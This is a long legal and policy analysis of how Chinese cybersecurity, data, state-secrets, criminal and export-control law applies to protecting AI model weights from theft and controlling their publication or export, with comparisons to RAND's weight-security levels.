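Those who store weights must take protective measures, but a theft does not by itself prove that they failed to do so. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, write that enforcement depends on the question "what is reasonable cybersecurity?" They expect companies with proportionate controls, certificates and audits to have stronger legal defences. A developer that met every requirement and still lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service would have a decent defence.

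Article 29 is the Cybersecurity Law's closest equivalent to a publication control. It forbids providing programs or tools "specifically used" for activities such as breaking into networks or stealing data. A general model falls outside that wording, even if it is good at hacking. A model further trained solely to break into networks might fall within it, and giving the weights away would be as unlawful as selling them. A company that breaks this rule faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and the police can detain an individual for up to 15 days.

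### The amendments of January 2026

The first amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The amendment added an article on AI, raised fines and extended the law's reach abroad.

Article 20, the AI provision, commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. Zhou and colleagues interpret it as making training data a key regulatory concern. But the article creates no duty for developers and does not mention trained models. It is also weak evidence about the purpose of Chinese policy on weights, because it commits the state to both promoting and supervising AI.

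The amendment also renumbered the articles, and some commentary published since then still uses the old numbers.

| Subject | Article before 2026 | Article now |
|---|---|---|
| MLPS and the duty to protect network data | 21 | 23 |
| Emergency plans and incident reports | 25 | 27 |
| Critical information infrastructure | 31 | 33 |
| Storing its operators' important data in China | 37 | 39 |
| Fines for neglecting security duties | 59 | 61 |

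Before 2026 the authorities could fine an ordinary operator at most 100,000 yuan for neglecting these duties. Under Article 61 a first failure now brings a warning and possibly a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan if the company refuses to correct the problem or the failure harms cybersecurity. Severe consequences, such as a large-scale data leak, bring a fine of 500,000 to 2 million yuan, and exceptionally severe ones bring 2 million to 10 million. Individuals directly responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan.

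Fang Yu (方禹) notes in a commentary on the amendment, *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, that large-scale data leaks are a new ground for punishment. The law does not define "large-scale". A stolen 700-gigabyte weight file is large by volume, but it is a single model and may contain hardly anyone's personal records. A regulator who counted the people affected could decide the leak was small.

As with the Data Security Law, a leading developer could afford even the maximum fine, about US$1.5 million. A developer that hopes to sell access to its model already has a stronger reason to protect the weights. The fines matter more for companies that would themselves lose little from a theft, such as a cloud provider that stores someone else's model.

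Under Article 73, regulators can reduce or waive a penalty where China's general law on administrative penalties allows it, for instance when a company has repaired the harm. This offers limited help to a developer whose weights have been stolen, because fixing the hole in its network does not recover the copies. Article 77 lets the authorities pursue people abroad who endanger China's cybersecurity and, in severe cases, freeze their assets. That could deter a foreign company with business in China but would be unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

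### How a system gets its level

The MLPS grades computer systems, so a weight file has no level of its own. The developer must first decide where each system begins and ends. Under the national grading guide, GB/T 22240-2020, a system needs an identifiable party responsible for its security, a fairly independent function and several connected resources. A developer might treat its training cluster, with the attached storage and management network, as one system and its public chatbot as another.

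This boundary matters because engineers may copy a checkpoint to a test server, a backup site or a partner's machines, and each copy gets only the protection of the system that holds it. Protecting a cluster well is of little use if the same checkpoint is also on a poorly protected test server.

The developer then considers what a failure would harm and how badly, once for information being leaked or altered and once for the system no longer working. The higher result sets the level.

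| What the failure harms | General harm | Serious harm | Especially serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights of individuals, companies and other organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

As in the grading of data, a company's private losses count for little: they can never take a system above level 2.

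Operators first assign their own level, which the police ministry's management measures for the scheme (*信息安全等级保护管理办法*) describe as "autonomous grading" under police supervision. From level 2 upwards, outside experts review the proposed level, and the industry regulator, if there is one, approves it. The filing rules (*信息安全等级保护备案实施细则*) then give the operator 30 days to file with the police at city level or above. A level 3 filing also includes a network diagram, the company's security rules, a list of its security products and the experts' opinion. The police can send back a filing if they think the level is wrong.

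The operator then builds its protection to the baseline standard, GB/T 22239-2019, and has a licensed organisation test it. Testers follow a companion standard, GB/T 28448-2019, and the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information Security Technology* (2019) is a guide to the whole process. *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020), issued by the police ministry and translated by DigiChina, calls for annual tests at level 3 and above, and for new systems at those levels to pass before they start operating.

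These are all recommended ("T") standards, but a developer can hardly ignore them, because Article 23 requires operators to meet the scheme's requirements and testers use the standards to measure compliance.

Companies that grade their own systems have a reason to choose a low level, because a higher one costs more and brings closer supervision. Expert and police review should catch obvious cases but is less likely to catch a developer that understates what its model can do. Outside reviewers can easily see why a hospital database is sensitive, but they would need to run their own tests to judge an unreleased model.

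### A cluster with unreleased weights

Suppose a developer in Shanghai has just trained a model stronger than any open one, and the weights are still on the cluster. If the cluster stopped working, the developer would lose time and money but the public would barely notice, which points to protection level 1 or 2. The level therefore depends on what would happen if someone stole or altered the weights.

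The cluster would be at level 2 if the developer concluded that a theft would hurt only the developer, or would cause no more than general harm to the public. That conclusion is natural for a mediocre model. It is also reasonable for a model that the developer plans to publish next week, because the thief would have it only a few days early.

Level 3 would apply if criminals could use the model to seriously disrupt hospitals or payment systems, or if the theft did general harm to national security. It is unclear whether losing a technological lead to a foreign company counts as harm to national security. The 2008 edition of the grading guide expressly included damage to China's economic competitiveness and technological strength. The 2020 edition's shorter list omits technological strength but ends with a general category for other harms to national security. A developer could still use that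 category to justify level 3 on the asset view.

For level 4, the developer would have to expect serious harm to national security or especially serious harm to the public. For example, a foreign military might use the model to find flaws in Chinese government networks, or a terrorist group might use it to develop a biological weapon.

Most leading developers would probably choose level 3. Open Security Architecture's *GB/T 22239-2019 Multi-Level Protection Scheme 2.0 (Level 3)* describes it as the level for government, finance, healthcare and energy systems, so reviewers know it well. The grading guide also expects at least level 3 for big data platforms that hold large amounts of personal information. A developer that kept its users' conversations on the cluster could need level 3 for that reason alone. If an authority had confirmed that the weights were important data, level 3 would be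 the minimum.

A developer that filed at Level 4 would be telling the police that outsiders could do grave harm with its weights. If it also planned to publish those weights, it would have to explain why.

If the developer rents its cluster, the cloud company must grade its platform at least as high as the systems that run on it. The cloud company protects the buildings and machines, while the developer is responsible for its own accounts, software and encryption keys. The cloud company's protections do not stop an intruder who logs in with an engineer's stolen password.

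### What level 3 demands

The level 3 requirements cover ten areas, from the physical site to daily operations. The ones that matter most for weights require the developer to:

- give each user a separate account and require at least two forms of identification at login, one of them cryptographic;
- limit staff to the permissions they need, with access rules that can distinguish between individual files;
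- record the important actions of every user, and protect and back up the logs;
- encrypt important data in storage and in transit, and check that nobody has altered it;
- detect attacks from inside as well as outside the network, and check for or block unauthorised connections to outside networks;
- check the background of new staff, have them sign confidentiality agreements and remove their access when they leave;
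- commission regular tests and fix the weaknesses that testers find.

File-level access rules are useful because they let a developer open its training code to a large team and its checkpoints to only a few people. The encryption rule is less certain to help. "Important data" in the baseline standard is a looser term than the legal grade, and its examples are login credentials, important business data and important personal information. Unreleased weights are important business data for an AI company, but the standard does not name them, so a developer that encrypted only its user database might still pass if the tester was inattentive.

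In 2025 the police ministry made the process more demanding through two letters, dated 8 March and 27 April. *网络安全 2026* (2026), a report by the Chinese security company 绿盟 (NSFOCUS), explains that operators had to update their filings and complete a survey of the data they hold. Instead of giving a score out of 100, test reports now conclude that a system complies, basically complies or does not comply, and they include an appendix on major risks and how the operator has dealt with them. This format should make an unprotected store of checkpoints harder to overlook, provided that the developer included the weights in its survey.

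The police may also start testing systems themselves. A draft of the ministry's inspection measures, *公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法*, would let them scan systems online for weaknesses. City-level police could try to break into systems outside critical infrastructure, after warning the operator and without disrupting its work. This would be a useful check, because companies normally hire their own testers.

The 2019 baseline has extra chapters for cloud computing, mobile internet, connected devices and industrial control systems, but none for AI models, so a tester who visits a training cluster has to rely on the general chapters and, where they apply, the cloud ones. Ma Jun (马俊) reported in the Global Times article *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (2026) that generative AI was a main topic at the scheme's technical conference in Chengdu that January. Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering argued that nobody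 can draw a firm security boundary around generative AI systems, because the computers and operating systems they run on will always have flaws.

### Comparison with RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, sets out a scheme specifically for weights. This scheme also has five levels, each defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop. Chinese operators choose a level according to the possible harm, but China's baseline standard also describes the attackers each level should withstand.

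| Level | Attackers in the MLPS baseline | Attackers in RAND's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals with very few resources | Amateurs |
| 2 | Small outside groups with few resources | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised outside groups with fairly rich resources | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Hostile state-level organisations with rich resources | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
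| 5 | Not described | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies |

The baseline leaves level 5 to a special regime, as *GBT22239 2019* (2019), an English version of the standard, explains.

A level 3 certificate under the protection scheme does not show that a developer meets RAND's level 3, although the two sets of levels look similar. RAND's measures rely on the fact that very few people need to copy a finished weight file. They include keeping all copies on a few closely monitored machines and letting staff use the model only through narrow interfaces that don't release the weights. The Chinese baseline also has to work for hospitals and banks, where many employees need to open records every day.

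The level 3 baseline falls furthest short against insiders. It requires the company to check engineers' backgrounds and keep logs, so an authorised engineer who copied the weights would leave a trace. But it does not require a second person's approval for the copy or a limit on how much data can leave the cluster. An engineer can send out even a large weight file within a couple of hours, so a security team that reads the logs the next morning will be too late to stop it.

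The baseline also does little to protect weights in use. Its encryption rule covers storage and transmission, but chips normally need unencrypted weights to run the model, and someone who controls the machine can then copy them from memory. RAND recommends confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts the memory and releases the keys only to approved software. The closest MLPS rule requires operators to clear sensitive data from memory before another user gets the space, which doesn't protect the weights while the model is running.

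Level 4 adds a requirement that data crossing the edge of the network pass through isolation or a change of communication protocol. This would make it harder to send a large file out unnoticed, but would not stop someone who was allowed to carry a drive out of the building.

### Whether a developer could be critical infrastructure

Article 33 of the Cybersecurity Law gives examples of industries with critical information infrastructure, including telecommunications and information services, energy, transport, finance and e-government. It also covers any other system whose damage, failure or data leakage could severely endanger national security or the public interest. Because a leak is enough, a system storing sufficiently dangerous weights could meet this test even if their theft disrupted no services.

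Under the State Council's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure, the departments that supervise each industry decide which systems qualify. They consider how important a system is to the industry's core business, how much harm its failure or a data leak would cause, and how far the effects would spread to other industries. The department then notifies the operator. There is no public list, so outsiders cannot tell whether any AI developer operates a designated system.

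A training cluster is a weak candidate on two of these factors, because other industries don't stop working when a training run stops. The hosted service of a leading model would be a stronger candidate if banks and government offices came to depend on it. A large cloud company is the most likely candidate, because thousands of organisations already rely on its machines. The police ministry's 2020 opinions expressly include cloud platforms that meet the criteria. A small developer that stores its weights on such a platform might therefore have them inside critical infrastructure without being designated itself.

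The 2025 police letters add that level 5 is an important factor in designation, though 绿盟 notes that level 5 and designation are not equivalent. This matters little for now, because a developer would choose level 5 only if it expected especially serious harm to national security.

Designation would partly fill the gap in the rules on insiders, because Article 36 requires security background checks on everyone in a key position. It also requires a dedicated security department and regular drills. Operators must have their networks tested every year and undergo a national security review before buying products that may affect national security. Article 39 would require them to store the weights in China only if the weights were graded as important data. Operators that neglect their security duties face fines of up to 1 million yuan, and heavier penalties if the consequences are severe.

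### Whether a developer must report stolen weights

Article 27 requires operators to report incidents "in accordance with regulations". The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, set out the details. The CAC's explanation, *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问*, defines an incident as something that damages networks, systems or their data and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a technical fault or human action, so the definition covers damage by a dishonest employee as well as by a hacker.

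Operators must report incidents that the measures grade as "relatively major" or worse. An ordinary company has four hours to notify the provincial cyberspace authorities, and a critical infrastructure operator has one hour to notify its supervising department and the police. An incident meets the threshold if, for example, it involves the theft of more than 1 million people's personal information, causes a direct economic loss of more than 5 million yuan, or involves the theft of important data that poses a fairly serious threat to national security or social stability.

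The theft of model weights fits these criteria poorly. Training may have cost hundreds of millions of yuan, but the developer still has the model, so its direct loss may be limited to the cost of investigation and repairs. Lost sales could be much larger, but they are hard to prove within four hours and arguably indirect. The criterion for important data applies only if the weights are classified as important data. A general category for other serious threats could cover a model that is useful for cyberattacks, though the developer would have to judge that itself.

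The published criteria do not make a stolen model's capability a reason to report on its own. A developer that lost the weights of a leading model would still be wise to report the theft, because the Data Security Law has its own duty to report data incidents and the authorities would be more lenient about an unnecessary report than a late one. If the model was good at finding software flaws, an early report could also let the authorities warn hospitals and banks before the thief had learned to use it.

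### The standard for generative AI services

GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is the standard in this field one would most expect to protect weights. Its drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, which all have weights to protect.

However, the standard deals mainly with the content that models generate. It lists 31 risks in training data and output, such as discrimination, copyright infringement and incitement to subversion. Providers must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of the listed risks. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) mostly translates it as "safety" because the standard is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems,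 and much less about deliberate sabotage.

A few provisions help protect weights. Providers must separate the environment where they train models from the one where they run them for users, to prevent data leaks and improper access. This could keep an intruder who broke into a chatbot's servers from reaching unreleased checkpoints, although the standard allows separation by software alone. The released model's weights would still be exposed, because they have to be on the servers that answer users.

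Providers must also monitor what users type for attempts to steal data, check models regularly for backdoors and keep backups of the models. The backdoor checks address tampering, and the backups are meant to keep the service running, though each extra copy gives a thief another target. For models that run on a user's own device, the standard requires official activation, content filters and security updates, but not measures to stop users from extracting the weights.

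The standard recommends storing safety annotation data, the labelled examples that teach a model to behave safely, separately from other data. It has no similar recommendation for the finished weights, which shows how little the drafters considered theft of the model itself.

The standard also applies only to services offered to the public. It does not cover a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for internal research, but that company is still subject to the MLPS and the general duties in Article 23.

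## Whether weights can be state secrets

A weight file becomes a state secret only if someone with the legal power to classify it does so. A developer has duties under the data and cybersecurity rules as soon as it stores weights, but a private company probably has none under the State Secrets Law until an official classifies its weights, however dangerous the model is.

Article 13 of the law lists six kinds of matter that can be secret: major state decisions, defence, foreign affairs, the economy and society, science and technology, and state security and criminal investigation. The secrecy administration can also designate other matters. Officials must classify any of these matters if a leak could harm China's security or interests. Commercial weights would fall under science and technology, and the weights of a military model under defence.

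The word "interests" makes this test broad. The 2015 rules on scientific secrets from the science ministry and the secrecy administration count a loss of China's international competitiveness in science and technology as a relevant harm. Someone who regards weights as national assets could argue that the unreleased weights of a leading model easily meet the test.

In practice, officials classify information by consulting lists. The secrecy administration draws up these lists, alone or with the central body responsible for the relevant field, and the Central Military Commission draws up those for military matters. Under the administration's 2025 rules on classification, *国家秘密定密管理规定*, a list gives each item's name, its secrecy level, how long it stays secret and who may know it.

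A list of what counts as a state secret can itself be secret, or public only in part. The version of the 2020 surveying and mapping list (*测绘地理信息管理工作国家秘密范围的规定*) on the Yinchuan government's website omits the first entry in its catalogue. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that another list already mentions AI models. The surveying list's lowest grade includes information whose leak would damage China's core surveying technology or the protection of its intellectual property, so officials do sometimes classify technology to keep a lead.

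When a matter seems to meet the law's test but no list covers it, the State Council's implementing regulations, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), require the agency to propose a grade, protect the matter in the meantime and report it within 10 working days. The secrecy authorities then have another 10 working days to decide.

The law has three grades, named here as in LexisNexis' translation:

| Grade | Harm that a leak would do to national security and interests | Normal maximum period | Who may classify |
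|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (绝密) | Especially serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies |
| Secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | Central, provincial and city-level bodies |
| Confidential (秘密) | Some | 10 years | Central, provincial and city-level bodies |

These bodies can delegate the power in writing, generally for up to five years. They can delegate it to an organisation that regularly produces secrets (an average of at least six a year over three years) or to a contractor dealing with particular items.

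Even 10 years is longer than companies have been selling access to large language models. But agencies must review their secrets every year and declassify anything whose release would no longer do harm. A model's weights might meet that test soon after a rival publishes a better model.

Article 29 of the classification rules also prohibits classifying certain matters, including trade secrets, matters that are already lawfully public, and matters whose spread nobody can control. Officials therefore cannot classify DeepSeek's or Moonshot's published weights as state secrets, however dangerous they prove to be.

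### What would follow for a classified weight file

The law forbids storing or processing state secrets on ordinary systems, so weights classified as state secrets would have to move to a classified information system that the secrecy authorities have tested and approved before use. The rules protecting these systems are separate from the MLPS. The law also forbids connecting a classified system to the internet without approved safeguards. A developer could no longer keep the weights on a normal training cluster or serve the model to the public through an app.

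Top secret files have extra protection. Nobody may copy or download them without the consent of the body that classified them or its superior, and at least two people must accompany any drive that holds them. These rules would provide some of the protection against dishonest insiders that level 3 of the MLPS lacks.

Agencies must vet people before putting them in classified posts. Those people need official approval to leave China, which the authorities must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or seriously harm national interests. When someone leaves the job, a cooling-off period restricts their travel and new employment.

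The travel limits reported at Alibaba and DeepSeek in May 2026 look similar to those in the secrecy rules, but officials reportedly chose people by the strategic importance of their work. The secrecy rules would not cover an engineer who handles only unclassified commercial models. A more likely legal basis is the Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, which allows the state security authorities to stop any Chinese citizen from leaving the country if their departure could endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests.

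Publication would be illegal until the weights were declassified. The agency that classified them could declassify them by officially releasing them. If someone leaked the weights, the agency would have 24 hours to report the leak. A Chinese website hosting the file would have to stop transmitting it, keep records and notify the authorities, but these steps would not remove copies from foreign websites. A Chinese website that fails to take remedial measures faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan in serious cases.

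### Work secrets

The 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law added a lesser category called work secrets. Article 64 defines these as matters an agency produces or obtains in its work that are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. Central government bodies set the detailed scope for their own fields. In serious cases, the people responsible for a leak face disciplinary action.

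Foreign companies worried that the vague category of "work secrets" would cover ordinary business information. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that it applies mainly to government staff. The law's wording supports this because it ties work secrets to an agency's functions.

A city government that adapted an open model on internal enforcement files might well have to treat the adapted weights as a work secret. The word "obtains" could also cover unreleased weights that a developer gave to a ministry for testing. The ministry's staff would then have to protect their copy, but the developer could still publish its own.

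### A private company's commercial model

If a start-up trains a leading model with its own money and public data, nobody in the company has the power to classify it. The classification rules are also written for agencies classifying what they produced themselves, and no ministry produced this model.

Unreleased weights are probably trade secrets. According to Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws*, the rules of June 2026 define a trade secret as information that is not publicly known, has commercial value and is protected by confidentiality measures. Shanghai's market regulators issued a trade secret guide for AI companies, *人工智能行业企业商业秘密保护指南*, in November 2024. If the weights are trade secrets, Article 29 of the classification rules prevents officials from classifying them as state secrets.

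The state could probably get around this protection. The secrecy administration and a ministry could add models above some level of capability to a secrecy list. An authorised body could then classify the start-up's weights and argue that something so important to national security had never been merely a trade secret. The rules do not explain how to settle such a dispute with a private owner, but the secrecy authorities decide whether an unclear matter is secret, so the company would probably lose.

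Classification would be a poor way to protect a commercial asset, because the company could no longer sell public access to the model, even in China. A transfer control could keep the weights from foreigners while still letting the company sell that access. Classification makes more sense if officials think a model is too dangerous for the public to use. They would have to act before the company published it.

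### A model built under a government or military contract

Suppose instead that the air force hires the start-up to build a model for planning missions. The air force, or another military body with the power to classify, would set the secrecy grade under the Central Military Commission's rules. In a civilian contract, the agency placing the order would set the grade, sign a confidentiality agreement with the company and supervise the work throughout.

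The implementing regulations limit which companies can take on classified work. A company must normally be at least a year old, with no criminal record and no leak in the past year, and its staff on the project must be Chinese nationals. Weapons research also requires a special secrecy qualification.

The contract does not make everything produced under it secret. A chatbot that explains tax forms to the public, for example, has no obvious reason to be classified. Under the rules for classified research, agencies are to mark the specific parts that are secret where they can identify them. They can do this for a paragraph in a report, but nobody can identify the particular weights that contain a mission-planning method, so the whole file would probably take the classification grade of the most sensitive thing the model had learned.

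Checkpoints would also need to be classified. An engineer may save several a day, so the air force could hardly classify each one separately. It could give the company limited power to classify them, or it could set grades for the project's outputs in advance and apply those to each new checkpoint.

The company could still publish an earlier commercial model that the secret one was based on, as long as the earlier model contained nothing from the project. Engineers who worked on both would need approval to travel.

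### A commercial model adapted on classified data

A ministry might also download an open model and train it further on classified reports. The resulting weights would be the easiest to classify, because the reports are already secret. The ministry would use derivative classification, which gives new material the grade of the secret it came from. Any agency can do this for its own work, even if it has no power to classify new secrets.

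The regulations require derivative classification of new material that is identical to a secret, includes its marked secret parts, or summarises, edits or elaborates on it. The body that classified the original secret can also require derivative classification. An adapted model that can repeat or summarise the reports plainly qualifies.

A model that learned only the format of the reports is harder to judge. Under the rules, agencies should not classify material derivatively if it does not summarise, edit or elaborate on the secret's content. But the ministry would have to show that nobody could extract that content from the weights. Failed attempts at extraction wouldn't prove this, because a better method might succeed, so a cautious official would classify the file.

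Weights can also become sensitive even if none of the training data is secret. Article 35 of the classification rules covers data that is harmless in small amounts but could do harm once combined. If such data meets the law's test for a secret and no list covers it, the agency must protect it and ask the responsible central body to decide. A model trained on thousands of unclassified records about power stations could raise this problem if it could identify the stations easiest to disable.

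The training would have to take place on a classified system. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued with the NDRC, tell government departments to keep state secrets and work secrets out of unclassified models. The guidelines allow models to be used in classified systems only in line with the secrecy authorities' requirements. A developer could supply its weights to the ministry but could not take the adapted version back to improve its next commercial release.

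As with the metals company's adapter, the original weights would stay public, and only the adapter, or a file combining it with those weights, would need a secrecy grade.

### Passing unclassified weights abroad

Most weights are unclassified, but someone who steals them could still commit a serious crime. Several provisions might apply:

| Provision | What it punishes | Must the weights be a state secret? | Maximum penalty |
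|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Law, Article 111 | Stealing, spying out, buying or unlawfully supplying state secrets or intelligence for a foreign party | No, "intelligence" is enough | Life, or death in the gravest cases under Article 113 |
| Criminal Law, Article 282 | Obtaining state secrets by theft, spying or purchase | Yes | 7 years |
| Criminal Law, Article 398 | Leaking state secrets, deliberately or through negligence | Yes | 7 years |
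| Criminal Law, Articles 219 and 219-1 | Infringing trade secrets, with a separate offence for supplying them to a foreign party | No | 10 years, or 15 if for a foreign party |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 4 | Stealing or unlawfully supplying state secrets, intelligence or other security-related documents, data, materials or items, with foreign involvement | No | 15 days' detention and a fine, if the act is not a crime |

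The word "intelligence" in Article 111 matters most for unclassified weights. In a 2001 interpretation, the Supreme People's Court defined it as matters that bear on national security and interests and have not been made public or should not be. The unreleased weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws could fit this definition. The weights of a merely valuable model could also fit if a court took "interests" to include economic competition.

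A suspect may not learn that something counts as intelligence until after passing it on. Under Article 63 of the implementing regulations, investigators and courts can ask the secrecy authorities whether the material is a state secret or intelligence, and the authorities normally have 30 days to answer. The 2001 interpretation offers some protection by requiring that a person who passes on unmarked material knew, or should have known, that it bore on national security and interests.

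CCTV reported in April 2022 that employees of a Shanghai technology company had collected mobile and railway signal data for a foreign client. The secrecy authorities assessed the data as intelligence, and the state security bureau arrested the employees under Article 111. Prosecutors could use the same approach against an engineer who sold unreleased weights to an American company, even if nobody had classified the weights.

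Article 111 is much less of a threat to a developer that exports its own model. It covers only unlawful supply, so a company that had followed the export and data rules would have a strong defence. Publishing the weights is safer still, because the 2001 interpretation treats sending state secrets or intelligence to a foreign party over the internet as a crime under Article 111, but its rule on posting material publicly mentions only state secrets, not intelligence. This makes it difficult to use the espionage laws as a general ban on open weights.

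The Counter-Espionage Law is broader because it covers security-related data whether or not the data counts as intelligence. But the act must also be unlawful and involve a foreign party. An engineer who stole weights for a Chinese rival would face trade secret charges instead.

Chinese courts hear state secrets cases in private, so the public might learn little about a prosecution over AI technology. Companies can also bring civil claims. In 2024 ByteDance sued a former intern for 8 million yuan, accusing him of sabotaging its model training. State secrets law had no obvious role in that case because the dispute was about tampering with a private company's work.

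### The proposal for a new offence

In July 2026, one of Reuters' sources described a proposal to make the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence. Other outlets worded the proposal differently. Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, called it a potential "national security offense", while heise's *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models* described a criminal offence in the national security law. RANE, a risk intelligence company, identified the law as the National Security Law of 2015, which is separate from the national security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in 2020. Quartz (2026) noted that the talks had no timeline and might not lead to any measures.

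The proposal suggests that officials think current law leaves valuable or dangerous technology exposed when it belongs to private companies and nobody has classified it. Deliberate theft is already a crime if the weights are a trade secret, so the gap there is mainly in how severe the punishment is and who investigates. The gap is clearer for careless leaks. Someone who negligently leaks a state secret can go to prison, but Chinese law has no equivalent crime for trade secrets. A developer that left a folder of unreleased checkpoints open to the internet would normally face the modest fines in the data and cybersecurity laws.

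A new offence could close this gap without classifying the weights, so the company could keep selling access to its model. The effect would depend heavily on how lawmakers defined a leak. If a leak meant disclosure without the owner's permission, developers could still publish their weights. If it meant disclosure without the state's permission, developers would need that permission to publish their own weights and could face prison for publishing without it.

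Citing the National Security Law would not create such an offence. The law sets out general duties and tasks for the state. Article 13 provides that people who endanger national security will be held responsible "according to law", but the statute defines no crimes and sets no prison terms. Under Article 3 of the Criminal Law, courts can convict someone only of an act that a law expressly makes a crime, and under the Legislation Law, only the national legislature can create crimes. The commerce ministry therefore could not create the offence through a notice or the export Catalogue.

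The legislature could add a penal clause to the National Security Law, but it normally creates new crimes by amending the Criminal Law. Such an amendment would have to define the technology covered, the conduct, the required intent or negligence, and the sentence. The Supreme People's Court could act more quickly by issuing a new interpretation that expressly treats certain unreleased weights as "intelligence" under Article 111 of the Criminal Law. This would make it easier to prosecute people who passed weights to foreigners, but it would not cover theft by a Chinese rival or a developer's careless leak.

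## What the export control catalogue says about weights

The laws on cybersecurity, data and state secrets never mention model weights, so applying them takes a good deal of interpretation. The October 2026 draft of the Catalogue requires less interpretation because it lists weights and checkpoints among the technologies whose export Beijing would restrict, and gives numerical criteria for which models are covered.

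### Two systems of export control

China controls technology exports through two systems. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, describes them as parallel but not fully overlapping. The first, which includes the Catalogue, is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the State Council's regulations on technology imports and exports. The second covers dual-use items and is based on the Export Control Law, which took effect on 1 December 2020.

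Under the Catalogue, an export is a transfer of technology from inside China to outside "through trade, investment, or economic and technological cooperation", according to a ministry explanation translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The Export Control Law also applies when a Chinese person or company supplies a controlled item to a foreigner inside China. If a developer in Beijing gave unreleased weights to a foreign engineer who stayed in the city, the Catalogue would not apply, but the Export Control Law's dual-use rules would apply if the weights were a controlled item.

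Model weights usually aren't covered by China's export control catalogue. The unified dual-use list that took effect in December 2024 has no entry for language models. However, Article 12 of the Export Control Law has a catch-all that requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows or should know that it may endanger national security or contribute to terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. A developer that sold weights to a buyer it knew was working on nerve agents would need a licence, however small the model. The catch-all is hard to apply to a public release because it works best when the exporter knows something about the recipient.

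A technology can also fall under both systems. Announcement No. 57 of 2023, which published the Catalogue in its present form, places any listed technology with both military and civilian uses under the export control rules. Those rules carry heavier penalties. An unlicensed exporter that earned little or nothing still faces a fine of 500,000 to 5 million yuan. The technology export regulations generally set fines at one to five times the unlawful income, which is hard to apply to a model that the developer gave away.

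A company that wants to export a technology restricted by the Catalogue must first apply to the commerce ministry, which has 30 working days to decide whether to allow serious negotiations with the foreign party. Once the two sides have signed a contract, the ministry has another 15 working days to decide whether to grant an export licence. Companies can freely export technology that the Catalogue does not list, but they must register the contract.

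This procedure is designed for exports to a foreign party under a contract. A developer that uploads weights to Hugging Face has neither in the usual sense, and it's debatable whether giving a file to everyone is "trade, investment, or economic and technological cooperation". The ministry has evidently decided that it is, because its spokesperson described open-sourcing a listed technology as an export that needs an automatic licence.

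### From recommendation algorithms to large models

The ministries have revised the Catalogue several times since 2001. AI became a prominent part of it on 28 August 2020, when they added several speech technologies and technology that uses data analysis to push personalised content to users. The American government was then pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. The entry on personalised content meant that ByteDance needed Beijing's approval to hand over the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos.

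That entry probably covers some weights already. A modern recommendation system learns from what people watch and stores most of what it learns in its weights, so a licence to use the system abroad would be worth little without them. The entry has no threshold for size or performance, so in principle it applies to less capable recommenders as well as to TikTok's.

A chatbot is harder to fit into the 2020 wording. One of the speech entries covers AI interfaces and gives "interactive understanding" as an example, which an official could stretch to cover a language model. But Chinese developers have published hundreds of language models without any sign that the ministry regarded them as restricted.

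The TikTok case also shows that Beijing can use a restricted entry as a bargaining tool. The restriction looked like a refusal in 2020, but in September 2025 a deputy head of the CAC said that the framework deal with Washington included licensing the algorithm.

Later revisions had little to do with AI until October 2026. The ministry's draft revision of December 2022 proposed deleting 32 entries and adding seven, which would have left 139. The final version, published on 21 December 2023, had 134. In July 2025 the ministries added battery technology and tightened an entry on gallium.

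The 2026 draft was still not final on 28 October, when Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) found neither an amended nor a final text on the ministry's website. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) also described the controls as proposed. Comments closed on 15 November. The 2022 draft took almost a year to become final, and the 2025 revision took about six months from the first draft, so a final version before the end of 2026 would be unusually quick. The ministries also alter drafts, as the change from 139 entries to 134 shows.

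### The three tests for a large model

Under the draft, the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations, which means a one followed by 26 zeros;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- its capability is at a "globally leading level", which a note in the annex defines as a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

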